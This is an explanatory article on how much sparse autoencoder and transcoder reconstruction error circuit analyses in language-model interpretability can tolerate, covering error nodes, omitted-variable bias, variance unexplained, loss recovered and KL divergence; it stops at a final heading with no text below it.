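# How much dictionary reconstruction error a circuit analysis can tolerate, and how it is measured

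## What does a dictionary leave out, and why does it matter for a circuit claim?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. For language models, they often start by training an auxiliary model, called a dictionary, that approximates the network's internal numbers as combinations of a few learned components, many of which a person can label. They then trace how those components affect each other and the output, and call the result a circuit. The dictionary never reproduces the internal numbers exactly. Whatever it misses still affects the network's output, so a circuit drawn only from the dictionary's components describes only part of the computation. How much the missing part matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it and on how much the researcher wants to conclude.

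### Activations, dictionaries and residuals

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position, a long vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. The vector at any of these places for a particular input is called an activation.

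A single coordinate of an activation seldom has just one meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions of those features then have to overlap, so one coordinate responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to undo this with a dictionary, a learned set of directions whose sparse combinations approximate the activation. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Each element of the dictionary is called a feature. It has a fixed direction and, on each input, its own activation, a single number that scales the direction and is usually zero.

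The most common dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An encoder turns the activation x into feature activations f_1, f_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions v_1, v_2 and so on, plus a constant vector c. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as an identity with a leftover term:

x = (c + f_1·v_1 + f_2·v_2 + …) + e

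The part in brackets is the reconstruction, and e is the residual, a vector with the same number of dimensions as the activation. Training rewards both close reconstruction and using few features. These goals conflict, so e does not go to zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model. These SAEs use 16 of their 32,768 features at each token position.

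A transcoder has the same parts, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*). Its residual is the MLP's true output minus the predicted one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

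The residual is structured rather than noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, which suggests that the dictionary mostly fails to learn whole subspaces. They also found that small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. Some of the residual probably consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned yet.

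### Circuits and error nodes

A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that a researcher claims produces some behaviour. Marks and colleagues looked for circuits behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They ran the model on pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and recorded how much more probability it assigned to "are" than to "is". For each node they estimated the indirect effect, which is how much that difference changes when the node's value is replaced with its value on the other input and the rest of the network is recomputed. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold and then did the same for the edges between nodes.

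Each node in their graph is either a feature activation at a particular token position or an error node, which carries the residual at one layer and token position. The features and residual add up to the real activation at every site, so the graph is a rewriting of the network itself. Without the error nodes, it would describe an approximation to the network, which might behave differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same procedure on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE after each of 26 layers and 425,984 features in total.

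Ameisen and colleagues build a different kind of graph, the attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. An edge from one feature to another equals the source's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the target, with attention patterns and normalisation held at their values on that prompt. The total input to a feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, provided that edges from error nodes are included. Error nodes themselves have no incoming edges (they "pop out of nowhere", as *Circuit Tracing* puts it), so a researcher tracing a path backwards has to stop when they reach one.

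Sometimes error nodes stop a trace at once. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. Features connected with refusal were visible further on, but nobody could trace them back to the part of the request that triggered them.

### The residual as an omitted variable

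Causal sufficiency, the assumption at risk here, is that a causal model includes every common cause of its variables. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, because low air pressure causes both. Someone who records only barometers and storms will see a dependence and may infer that one causes the other. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), which credits the term to Spirtes and colleagues, explains that under this assumption, a dependence between X and Y means that one causes the other. Without it, a hidden third variable may cause both.

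A circuit made only of features relies on causal sufficiency, meaning that no common cause of its variables is missing from the graph. If the reconstruction residual at an early layer feeds both a feature in the middle of the network and the output, it is a common cause that the graph omits. Such a graph assumes that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call "feature completeness." They reviewed ten interpretability papers, and none had a section stating its assumptions of this kind. Five used a validation score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what would have to be true for the claim to follow. The papers include some of the field's best-known work, but they were hand-picked and classified by one coder, so the review is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

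The size of the mistake follows from a short calculation. Let a be the activation of a feature and let b be some downstream quantity, such as the input to a later feature. The residual is a vector, but b responds to it along one direction only, so let the single number e stand for the residual's component in that direction. Measure all three from their averages and suppose that

b = w_a·a + w_e·e

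where w_a is the true effect of the feature. A researcher who leaves e out and regresses b on a gets the slope cov(a,b)/var(a). Substituting the expression for b gives cov(a,b) = w_a·var(a) + w_e·cov(a,e), and dividing by var(a) gives

estimated effect = w_a + w_e·cov(a,e)/var(a)

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. Take var(a) = 1, var(e) = 0.05, cov(a,e) = 0.1, w_a = 0.5 and w_e = 4. The estimate is 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, nearly twice the true effect, although the residual has a twentieth of the feature's variance. If the covariance were −0.125, the estimate would be zero and the analysis would miss a real path.

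The formula does not contain the variance of e, which only limits how large the covariance can be, through its square root. In the example, a and e have a correlation of about 0.45, which is not extreme. Because w_e makes the downstream quantity respond eight times as strongly to a unit of residual as to a unit of feature, the smaller variable accounts for more of the movement in b than the larger one does. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same dependence for networks trained to predict an outcome with a relevant variable left out. The bias grows with the strength of the omitted effect, and it persists even after a correction that makes the predictions uncorrelated with the omitted variable.

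Training tends to keep cov(a,e) near zero. If a feature's activation were linearly correlated with the residual over the training text, a small change to that feature's direction would usually lower the reconstruction error, so a well-fitted decoder should leave little correlation. But this applies only on average over the training text, and only to features and residuals of the same dictionary. Circuit studies often use narrow sets of prompts built from a template, and they relate features at one layer to residuals at another. SAE training does not force the covariance to zero in either case. Engels and colleagues predicted the residual from the whole activation, which contains the residual, so their results are only suggestive. It is safest to measure the covariance on the prompts being studied.

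### Where the analogy fails

The dictionary case differs greatly from the barometer case because researchers can measure what the dictionary leaves out. They can compute the residual on every input by subtraction, add it to the regression and recover the 0.5, whereas an economist usually has no record of an omitted variable.

Better still, the researcher can intervene by editing a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The error-preserving edit starts from the real activation and adds only the change in the decoded features, leaving e unchanged. The other edit replaces the activation with the reconstruction of the edited features, which also deletes e. In the example above, an input with a = 1 and e = 0.2 gives b = 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Setting a to zero with e held fixed lowers b to 0.8,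 and this change of 0.5 is the true effect of a. Setting a to zero and dropping e lowers b to zero, and a careless reader would attribute the whole change of 1.3 to the feature.

The edges of an attribution graph avoid this bias for a related reason. Ameisen and colleagues compute them from the network's weights, without regression. Hanna and Ameisen describe these direct effects as exact, provided that attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed. The omitted-variable formula therefore applies in full only to conclusions drawn from which features are active together.

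A weaker version of the problem remains under intervention, because residuals at later layers can respond to the edit. Suppose a later residual rises by 0.1 for every unit of a, and b responds to that residual with weight 4. Holding the residual fixed gives an effect of 0.5, while letting the network recompute it gives 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9. Here 0.9 is the feature's total effect, not a biased estimate, and 0.5 is the part that does not pass through anything the dictionary misses. An attribution graph treats error nodes as constants, so it omits the path through the later residual.

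Li measured this effect by altering single features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, predicting the resulting feature activations at layer 4, and inserting them into the model with the layer-4 residual kept at its old value. On a subject–verb agreement task, the more accurate of his two methods for predicting feature activations missed the true change in the model's output by an average of 0.285 logits (a logit is the model's raw score for a token). Predicting no change would have missed by only 0.237. The cruder method, which assumes that the same features stay active, missed by 0.146. This happens because the SAEs he used keep a fixed number of features active. When a small edit makes one feature drop out and another enter, the decoded activation jumps by more than the real one does, and the residual moves the other way to cancel the excess. In an SAE pair without that rule, the jumps were tiny.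 Holding the residual fixed is therefore sound at the site of the edit, but at later sites it tests something narrower than the researcher may have intended.

### Three claims that a circuit can support

Both recent surveys grade evidence by the claim it has to support. Shi and colleagues use six levels, from a feature's presence in the activations up to an explanation of the computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues count controls for reconstruction error among the stronger evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism. For circuits, three claims are worth separating because they can tolerate very different amounts of reconstruction error: that a path exists and has an effect, that it accounts for most of the behaviour, and that nothing else matters.

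Hanna and Ameisen claim that planning happens and affects the model's output. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and the circuit contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet produced. Setting such planning features to zero made the correct article less likely when that article was "an". Multiplying them by five helped smaller models that had got the article wrong, while multiplying random features did not. The planning features carried only a modest share of the graph's total influence on the output, but the claim would stand even if error nodes carried half of that influence. A faulty edit could undermine it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer by activating a dormant route, so the effect was real but did not come from the mechanism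 the model normally uses.

The claim that a path accounts for most of a behaviour is about the path's share of that behaviour, and every contribution from the residual counts against it. On the input with a = 1 and e = 0.2, the feature supplies 0.5 of b's value of 1.3, or 38%, so the path exists but does not account for most of b. Marks and colleagues measure the share with circuit faithfulness, the fraction of task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Their example circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It shows two plausible pathways but leaves most of the performance to other parts of the model. When a circuit includes error nodes, its faithfulness also includes their unexplained contribution. The completeness and replacement scores of attribution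 graphs therefore separate the influence of error nodes from that of features.

The claim that nothing outside the circuit matters is the hardest to support, and often the one people want, for instance when they ask whether a model ignores an applicant's gender. Lin and Liu call this "circuit completeness" and list it among the unstated assumptions of circuit work. A small residual is weak evidence for it, since a yes-or-no fact can take up very little variance. Marks and colleagues tested it more directly by removing a few of the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network running, including all error nodes. The model could no longer do the agreement task, so the residuals could not sustain the behaviour without those nodes, though they may still have contributed to it alongside them.

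In another experiment, the same group trained a classifier to predict profession from the model's activations, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, the classifier's output matched gender 87.4% of the time. After a person selected and removed the features that seemed to concern gender, the figure fell to 54.0%, where 50% would mean no relation. Gender information reaching the classifier through the residual would have kept the figure higher, even if no one had found a feature for it.

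## What does the fraction of variance unexplained tell us, and what does it miss?

The most common measure of what a dictionary misses is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the size of the residual with how much the activations vary. If x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation, then

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and both means run over many tokens. An FVU of 0 is perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a bad dictionary can score above 1. Many papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use this definition for a large set of public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They point out that FVU ignores the effect of the error on the model's output.

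### Choices that change the number

FVU divides the mean squared residual by the variance of the activations, and dividing by their mean squared length instead can make a dictionary look much better. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) writes the variance as the mean squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their average. Suppose the variance is 1, the average has a squared length of 9 and the mean squared residual is 0.2. FVU is then 20%, but dividing by the mean squared length gives 0.2/10, or 2%. A "normalised reconstruction error" could be either, so the denominator is worth checking before comparing two papers.

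The choice of tokens can matter even more. A few tokens, often the first in a text, have massive activations, meaning values far larger than the rest in a handful of coordinates. Squared error gives large values a lot of weight, so these tokens can dominate both averages in the formula. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w is that direction's share of the variance, FVU is a weighted average:

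FVU = w × (FVU along the dominant direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In GPT-2, that direction holds 97% of the variance (w = 0.97), so an SAE that misses 14% of the remaining variance has an FVU of about 0.03 × 14%, or 0.4%. The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

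Leaving out the first token fixes this in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan found almost no distortion in the public dictionaries of Gemma Scope, whose evaluation excludes special tokens. In its successor, Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the total. In Qwen Scope it was nearly 100 times the total, until they dropped the 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations. But the model uses the dominant direction to control attention, so it makes sense to report the total FVU as well as the FVU outside that direction.

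An average can also hide a failure on one group of tokens. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, compared a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B with one whose encoder mostly ignores the length of the activation. Both explained 77% of the variance. But on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE had an explained variance of −184, so its squared error was 185 times the variance within that quarter. They attribute this to the quarter varying little compared with the whole set. To be consistent with the overall 77%, the quarter's variance would have to be below 0.5% of the total. They also found that the reconstructions of these tokens were 9.5 times as long as the activations, and errors of that size should push the overall FVU far above 1. The figures may come from different tokens or different ways of averaging, so the size of the failure is uncertain. A researcher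 can avoid the problem by calculating FVU separately on the kinds of token that a circuit involves.

Averaging over layers can also hide a large error in one layer. Suppose one layer has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5, and another has a variance of 9 and a squared error of 0.9. Their FVUs are 50% and 10%, which average to 30%, while the total error divided by the total variance is 14%. The errors that Ameisen and colleagues published for their cross-layer transcoders are averages across layers, so they have the same limitation. The error was 11.5% for the transcoder of their 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, and 21.7% for that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the latter had 30 million features and used more of them per token.

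| Source | Model and site | Active features per token | Reported error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, MLP outputs, average over layers | 88 | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, MLP outputs, average over layers | 235 | 21.7% |
| Naihin and Stambler | Qwen3-8B, residual stream, layer 18 | 80 | 23% |
| Delisle and Tan | GPT-2, residual stream, layer 6 | 64 | 0.4% (about 14% outside the dominant direction) |
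| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B, residual stream, layer 14 | 64 | 0.04% (33% outside the dominant direction) |

The rows also differ in which part of the model the dictionary reconstructs. Lieberum and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but inserting the reconstruction into the model did more damage at the residual stream. They suggest this is because all earlier layers communicate with later ones through the residual stream, whereas one MLP contributes only a small part of it. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and an MLP adds an output with a variance of 4. An FVU of 20% then means a squared error of 20 for a residual stream dictionary, but only 0.8 for an MLP output dictionary. An error of 21.7% on MLP outputs is therefore much less damaging per layer than 23% on the residual stream, though a replacement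 model makes such an error at every layer.

### Equal residuals can have very different effects

Squared error weights all directions equally, but later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. For example, if an activation is (3, 1) and later layers set the difference between two logits to four times the second coordinate, the true difference is 4. Suppose one dictionary reconstructs the activation as (2, 1) and another as (3, 0). Both residuals have length 1, so they add the same amount to FVU. But the logit difference is still 4 with the first reconstruction and zero with the second.

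More generally, if a later quantity depends on the activation through a vector of weights r, a residual e changes it by

r·e = ‖r‖ × ‖e‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. FVU measures only ‖e‖. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, which gives 1/48. A residual that points along r therefore has about 48 times the effect of a typical random residual of the same length. This is the weight w_e from the omitted-variable calculation, which FVU leaves out.

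Models such as Qwen3-8B normalise the activation, dividing it by its length, before each attention block and MLP, so an error that only changes the activation's length has little effect on what those blocks compute. Naihin and Stambler tested this without an SAE by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's next-token distribution 219 times as much as swapping lengths, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are).

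Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE residuals do more damage than random perturbations of the same size, and called SAE errors pathological. But random directions are a weak baseline, since most directions have little effect on the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared SAE residuals with the difference between two real activations instead. According to Engels and colleagues, the excess damage then disappeared. SAE residuals seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes to the activation, so a random-noise baseline understates their effect.

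A poor reconstruction can also do little harm. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained some SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These reproduced the activation's direction much less accurately than ordinary SAEs that increased the model's loss by a similar amount. A good reconstruction can still lose a particular property, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error does not directly measure whether the property can be predicted from the reconstruction. For example, a researcher making a circuit claim about grammatical number would need to check whether number can still be predicted.

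### Does a low FVU mean that the features are right?

A circuit analysis needs features that correspond to what the network represents, as well as a small residual. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test the connection between the two on artificial data built from features they chose.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated activations from 50 true features, with an average of 11 active at a time, but allowed an SAE only five active features per input. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit.

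Replacing a correct feature with a wrong one can lower a dictionary's reconstruction error. In a simple example, two features, "German" and "legal", are at right angles and each contributes a vector of length 1. A third of the inputs are only German, a third are only legal and a third are both. The dictionary may use one feature per input. If it contains the two true features, it reconstructs the first two kinds of input perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the third, so the average squared error is 1/3. If a blend pointing halfway between the two replaces "legal", inputs that are only German or both have no error, and inputs that are only legal have a squared error of 1/2. The average falls to 1/6.

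Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit on active features is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves an SAE away from it even if it starts there. In one test, they started an SAE at the five true features of a small model in which two were active on average, but limited the SAE to 1.8. Its features became mixtures of the true ones. When the limit matched the true number, the SAE recovered the true features exactly. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate from the overlap between SAE features that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. If so, choosing the dictionary with the lowest FVU at a given sparsity may favour mixed features.

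Matching the sparsity does not always make FVU more informative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active per input. Each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some true features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features on every input, recovered 43%. FVU was therefore almost useless for telling a dictionary with 43% of the true features from one with 7%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, recovered 3 of the 3,200 and still explained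 about 67% of the variance.

Reconstruction error can be close to zero even when the features are wrong. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 training runs recovered all 256 true features. The average share of features that matched was under 4% in every setting, although reconstruction error was near its minimum. The SAEs reached this low error by using at least ten times as many features per input as had generated the data. The data were artificial and may be harder or easier than real activations, so these percentages do not carry over to language models, but they do show that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features.

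Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while forcing every feature to stay close to a random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. The constraint still allows some learning, since up to 36% of a feature's squared length can come from training. Even so, a difference of six percentage points is small if explained variance is supposed to show that the directions are meaningful.

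### Dictionaries with the same FVU can contain different features

When the true features are unknown, researchers can still train a dictionary twice and check whether the same features appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs for Llama-3-8B that differed only in their random starting point, or seed, shared only about 30% of their features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. But in one design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those from the 500-million-token run, rising to 29% at 50 million tokens. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in short training runs, the error can appear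 to have leveled off while features from different seeds are barely more alike than random directions.

Features that vary between runs can still be meaningful. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features tend to span the same subspaces in every run and that the stable ones carry most of the useful signal. Two dictionaries can describe the same subspace with different axes. But a circuit claim usually names individual features, and a claim about a subspace is weaker.

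The features that look most important can be the least stable across seeds. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five models with a strong dominant direction, an average of between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features failed to recur under another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of features whose other components cancel. Removing one feature breaks the cancellation and raises the loss a lot, so the feature appears important.

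This affected a task similar to those in circuit studies. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and edited them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". An edit counted as a success only if it responded to the subject and not to another noun in the sentence. With the ordinary ranking, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, it rose to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%. The dictionaries did not change, so their FVU was the same before and after.

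### Is the residual just noise?

A residual that depends on the input can have an effect in the same direction on every prompt of a template, and averaging over prompts will not remove that effect. If the residual were independent random noise, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce its effect to a tenth of its typical size on one prompt.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length, so the activation itself indicates which tokens the SAE will reconstruct badly. Their range of 15–72% for the residual vector needs a baseline, because the activation contains the residual. Suppose the residual e were noise unrelated to the reconstruction, with the same share of the variance in every direction. Its squared correlation with the activation x in any direction would be

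var(e)² / (var(e) × var(x)) = var(e)/var(x) = FVU

An SAE with an FVU of 20% would therefore show 20% predictability from pure noise. The bottom of the range is weak evidence of structure, but 72% is hard to explain by noise alone.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part of the reconstruction error linear error and the rest nonlinear error. They define the nonlinear part's FVU as the fraction of variance still unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction. In the middle layers they studied, this stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at a fixed sparsity, while the linear error shrank, so some error may remain however large the dictionary is. They also trained new SAEs on each part. The FVU was about 54% for linear error and about 59% for nonlinear error, and features from linear error scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. This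 suggests that the linear part contains more of the features the original SAE didn't learn, but the differences are small and come from one starting SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

Neither part is safe to ignore. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered its lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. They could also predict up to about 10% of the residual at one layer from the SAE reconstructions of the components feeding into it, which is more encouraging for circuit work because it means some of what an error node carries can be traced to its origin.

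### What FVU is good for

The proportional recovery is also the best evidence for FVU. Averaged over ordinary text, the size of a residual was a reasonable guide to the damage it did, at least for one family of SAEs at one layer. FVU takes little compute and detects failed training well. It can also help compare dictionaries of the same design if the site, tokens and sparsity are the same.

The fraction of variance unexplained is probably more useful for circuit analysis when researchers calculate it on the prompts they are studying. If it is high on a few tokens, as one would expect for the scrambled malware request, a trace through those tokens may stop at error nodes. The variance in the denominator should still come from a large sample of text, because activations on a handful of similar prompts may vary so little that even a small residual gives a high ratio.

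Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with zero error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the MLP's, which would show up as large errors on unusual inputs. Editing a feature can create such an input. To find out whether the transcoder then responds as the MLP does, a researcher has to make the same edit in the original network and compare the results.

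## How much does the model's output change when the reconstruction is spliced in?

Researchers use splicing to measure how later layers respond to losing what a dictionary misses, because squared error does not show this. They run the network on ordinary text, replace the activation at one site with its reconstruction, and let the remaining layers compute their predictions from it. This removes only the residual, the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction, so any change in the predictions is the effect of removing it. Researchers usually summarise the change with either loss recovered, which compares how well the intact and spliced networks predict the actual next token, or downstream KL divergence, which compares their full next-token distributions.

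### Loss recovered depends on its baseline

The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% (e⁻²), and a loss of 3 nats means about 5%. The usual score needs three losses:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

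L_intact is the loss of the unmodified network, and L_spliced is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in. L_ablated is the loss when the researcher replaces the activation with something uninformative, usually a vector of zeros. A score of 100% means that splicing doesn't change the loss, and a score of 0% means that splicing raises it as much as ablation does.

Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact network, 3 with the reconstruction spliced in, and 13 with zero ablation. Loss recovered is then 10/11, or about 91%, even though the typical probability of the right token has fallen from 14% to 5%, which is a severe loss of capability. The score is high because the baseline is so bad. The ablated network does worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of only 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

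Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, make the same objection: zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores high. Actual scores also bunch near the top of the scale. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained a separate SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The worst SAE raised the loss by 0.389 nats, more than five times the 0.070 of the best, but loss recovered was 94.5% for the worst and 98.9% for the best.

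The baseline also changes with the site. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas zeroing one MLP's output leaves every other component in place. Suppose that zeroing an MLP raises the loss by 0.1 nats and splicing in its transcoder raises it by 0.02. The transcoder then recovers 80% of the loss. If zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 11 nats, a residual stream SAE that raises it by 0.2 nats recovers 98%, even though it adds ten times as much loss as the transcoder.

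Some researchers use a different denominator. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the rise in loss by the intact network's loss and subtracts the result from 1, which is the same as 2 − L_spliced/L_intact. It warns readers not to compare this with scores based on ablation. The same splicing experiment can give very different percentages:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
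| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss increase | 3 − 2 | 1 nat |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 13 | (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) | 91% |
| Loss recovered, ablated loss of 6 | (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) | 75% |
| Score relative to the intact loss | 2 − 3/2 | 50% |

A paper that reports the three losses themselves lets the reader calculate any of these.

### Loss as an amount of training compute

The raw increase in loss, L_spliced − L_intact, needs no ablation baseline, but it is hard to tell whether an increase of 0.2 nats, for example, is large. Gao and colleagues suggest asking how much training compute would produce a model with the spliced network's loss. A developer who has trained a family of models of different sizes can fit a curve of loss against compute, find the compute that gives the spliced network's loss, and divide it by the compute used to train the intact model.

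"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports results for an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. With the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same SAE had a loss recovered of 98.2%.

Both numbers can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss 1.12 times as high, for example 2.24 instead of 2. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, a reconstruction that causes the same increase of 0.24 nats has a loss recovered of 97.8%. On the same assumed curve, the rise from 2 to 3 in the earlier example corresponds to training with about 1/3,300 of the compute.

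The same rise in loss also corresponds to a larger cut in compute for a stronger model. On this curve, going from 4.5 to 5 nats is equivalent to cutting compute to one-eighth, while going from 1.5 to 2 nats is equivalent to cutting it to about 1/315. Real curves level off towards a minimum loss, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a fixed limit on the loss increase would allow more degradation in a stronger model.

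Few people outside a model developer have the family of models needed to fit such a curve. The comparison also measures only average loss, while for a circuit claim it matters which abilities were lost. A spliced GPT-4 and a smaller model with the same loss may be bad at different things, and the dictionary may have lost one ability completely while preserving most others.

### What KL divergence adds

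Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that came next. KL divergence uses all of them. If the intact network gives the possible next tokens probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, and the spliced network gives them q_1, q_2 and so on, then

KL(P‖Q) = p_1 × ln(p_1/q_1) + p_2 × ln(p_2/q_2) + …

and the researcher averages this over many token positions. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

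Suppose the intact network gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and splicing changes them to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). If the first token comes next, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, in both cases. But the second and third most likely tokens have swapped places, and the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.42 nats.

The two measures are closely related. If r_1, r_2 and so on are the frequencies with which each token really follows this context, the average change in loss is

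L_spliced − L_intact = r_1 × ln(p_1/q_1) + r_2 × ln(p_2/q_2) + …

The expected change in loss uses the KL formula, but with the real token frequencies as weights instead of the original model's probabilities. If those probabilities are accurate, the two are equal. In the example, if the three tokens really follow 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the loss rises by 0.42 nats. If they follow 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, the original model was wrong about the last two, and the loss falls by 0.42 nats. The KL divergence is 0.42 in both cases. When a researcher averages over text, decreases in loss on some tokens can therefore offset increases on others. KL values can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

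KL depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the intact network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and splicing changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. With the intact distribution first, KL is 0.10 nats. With the spliced distribution first, it is 0.37 nats, because the second token's log ratio is weighted by 0.1 instead of 0.001. Papers differ in which order they use, so it helps to check before comparing their figures.

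Gao and colleagues measured both KL and the loss increase. For SAEs of one design with the same number of active features, both followed a power law in the mean squared error as the SAEs grew, so FVU is a good guide to the effect on the output when comparing such SAEs. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs did less damage than other designs. The relationship also no longer held when they changed the number of active features after training. FVU therefore cannot replace a splicing test when the dictionaries differ in design.

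### Does every change in the output matter?

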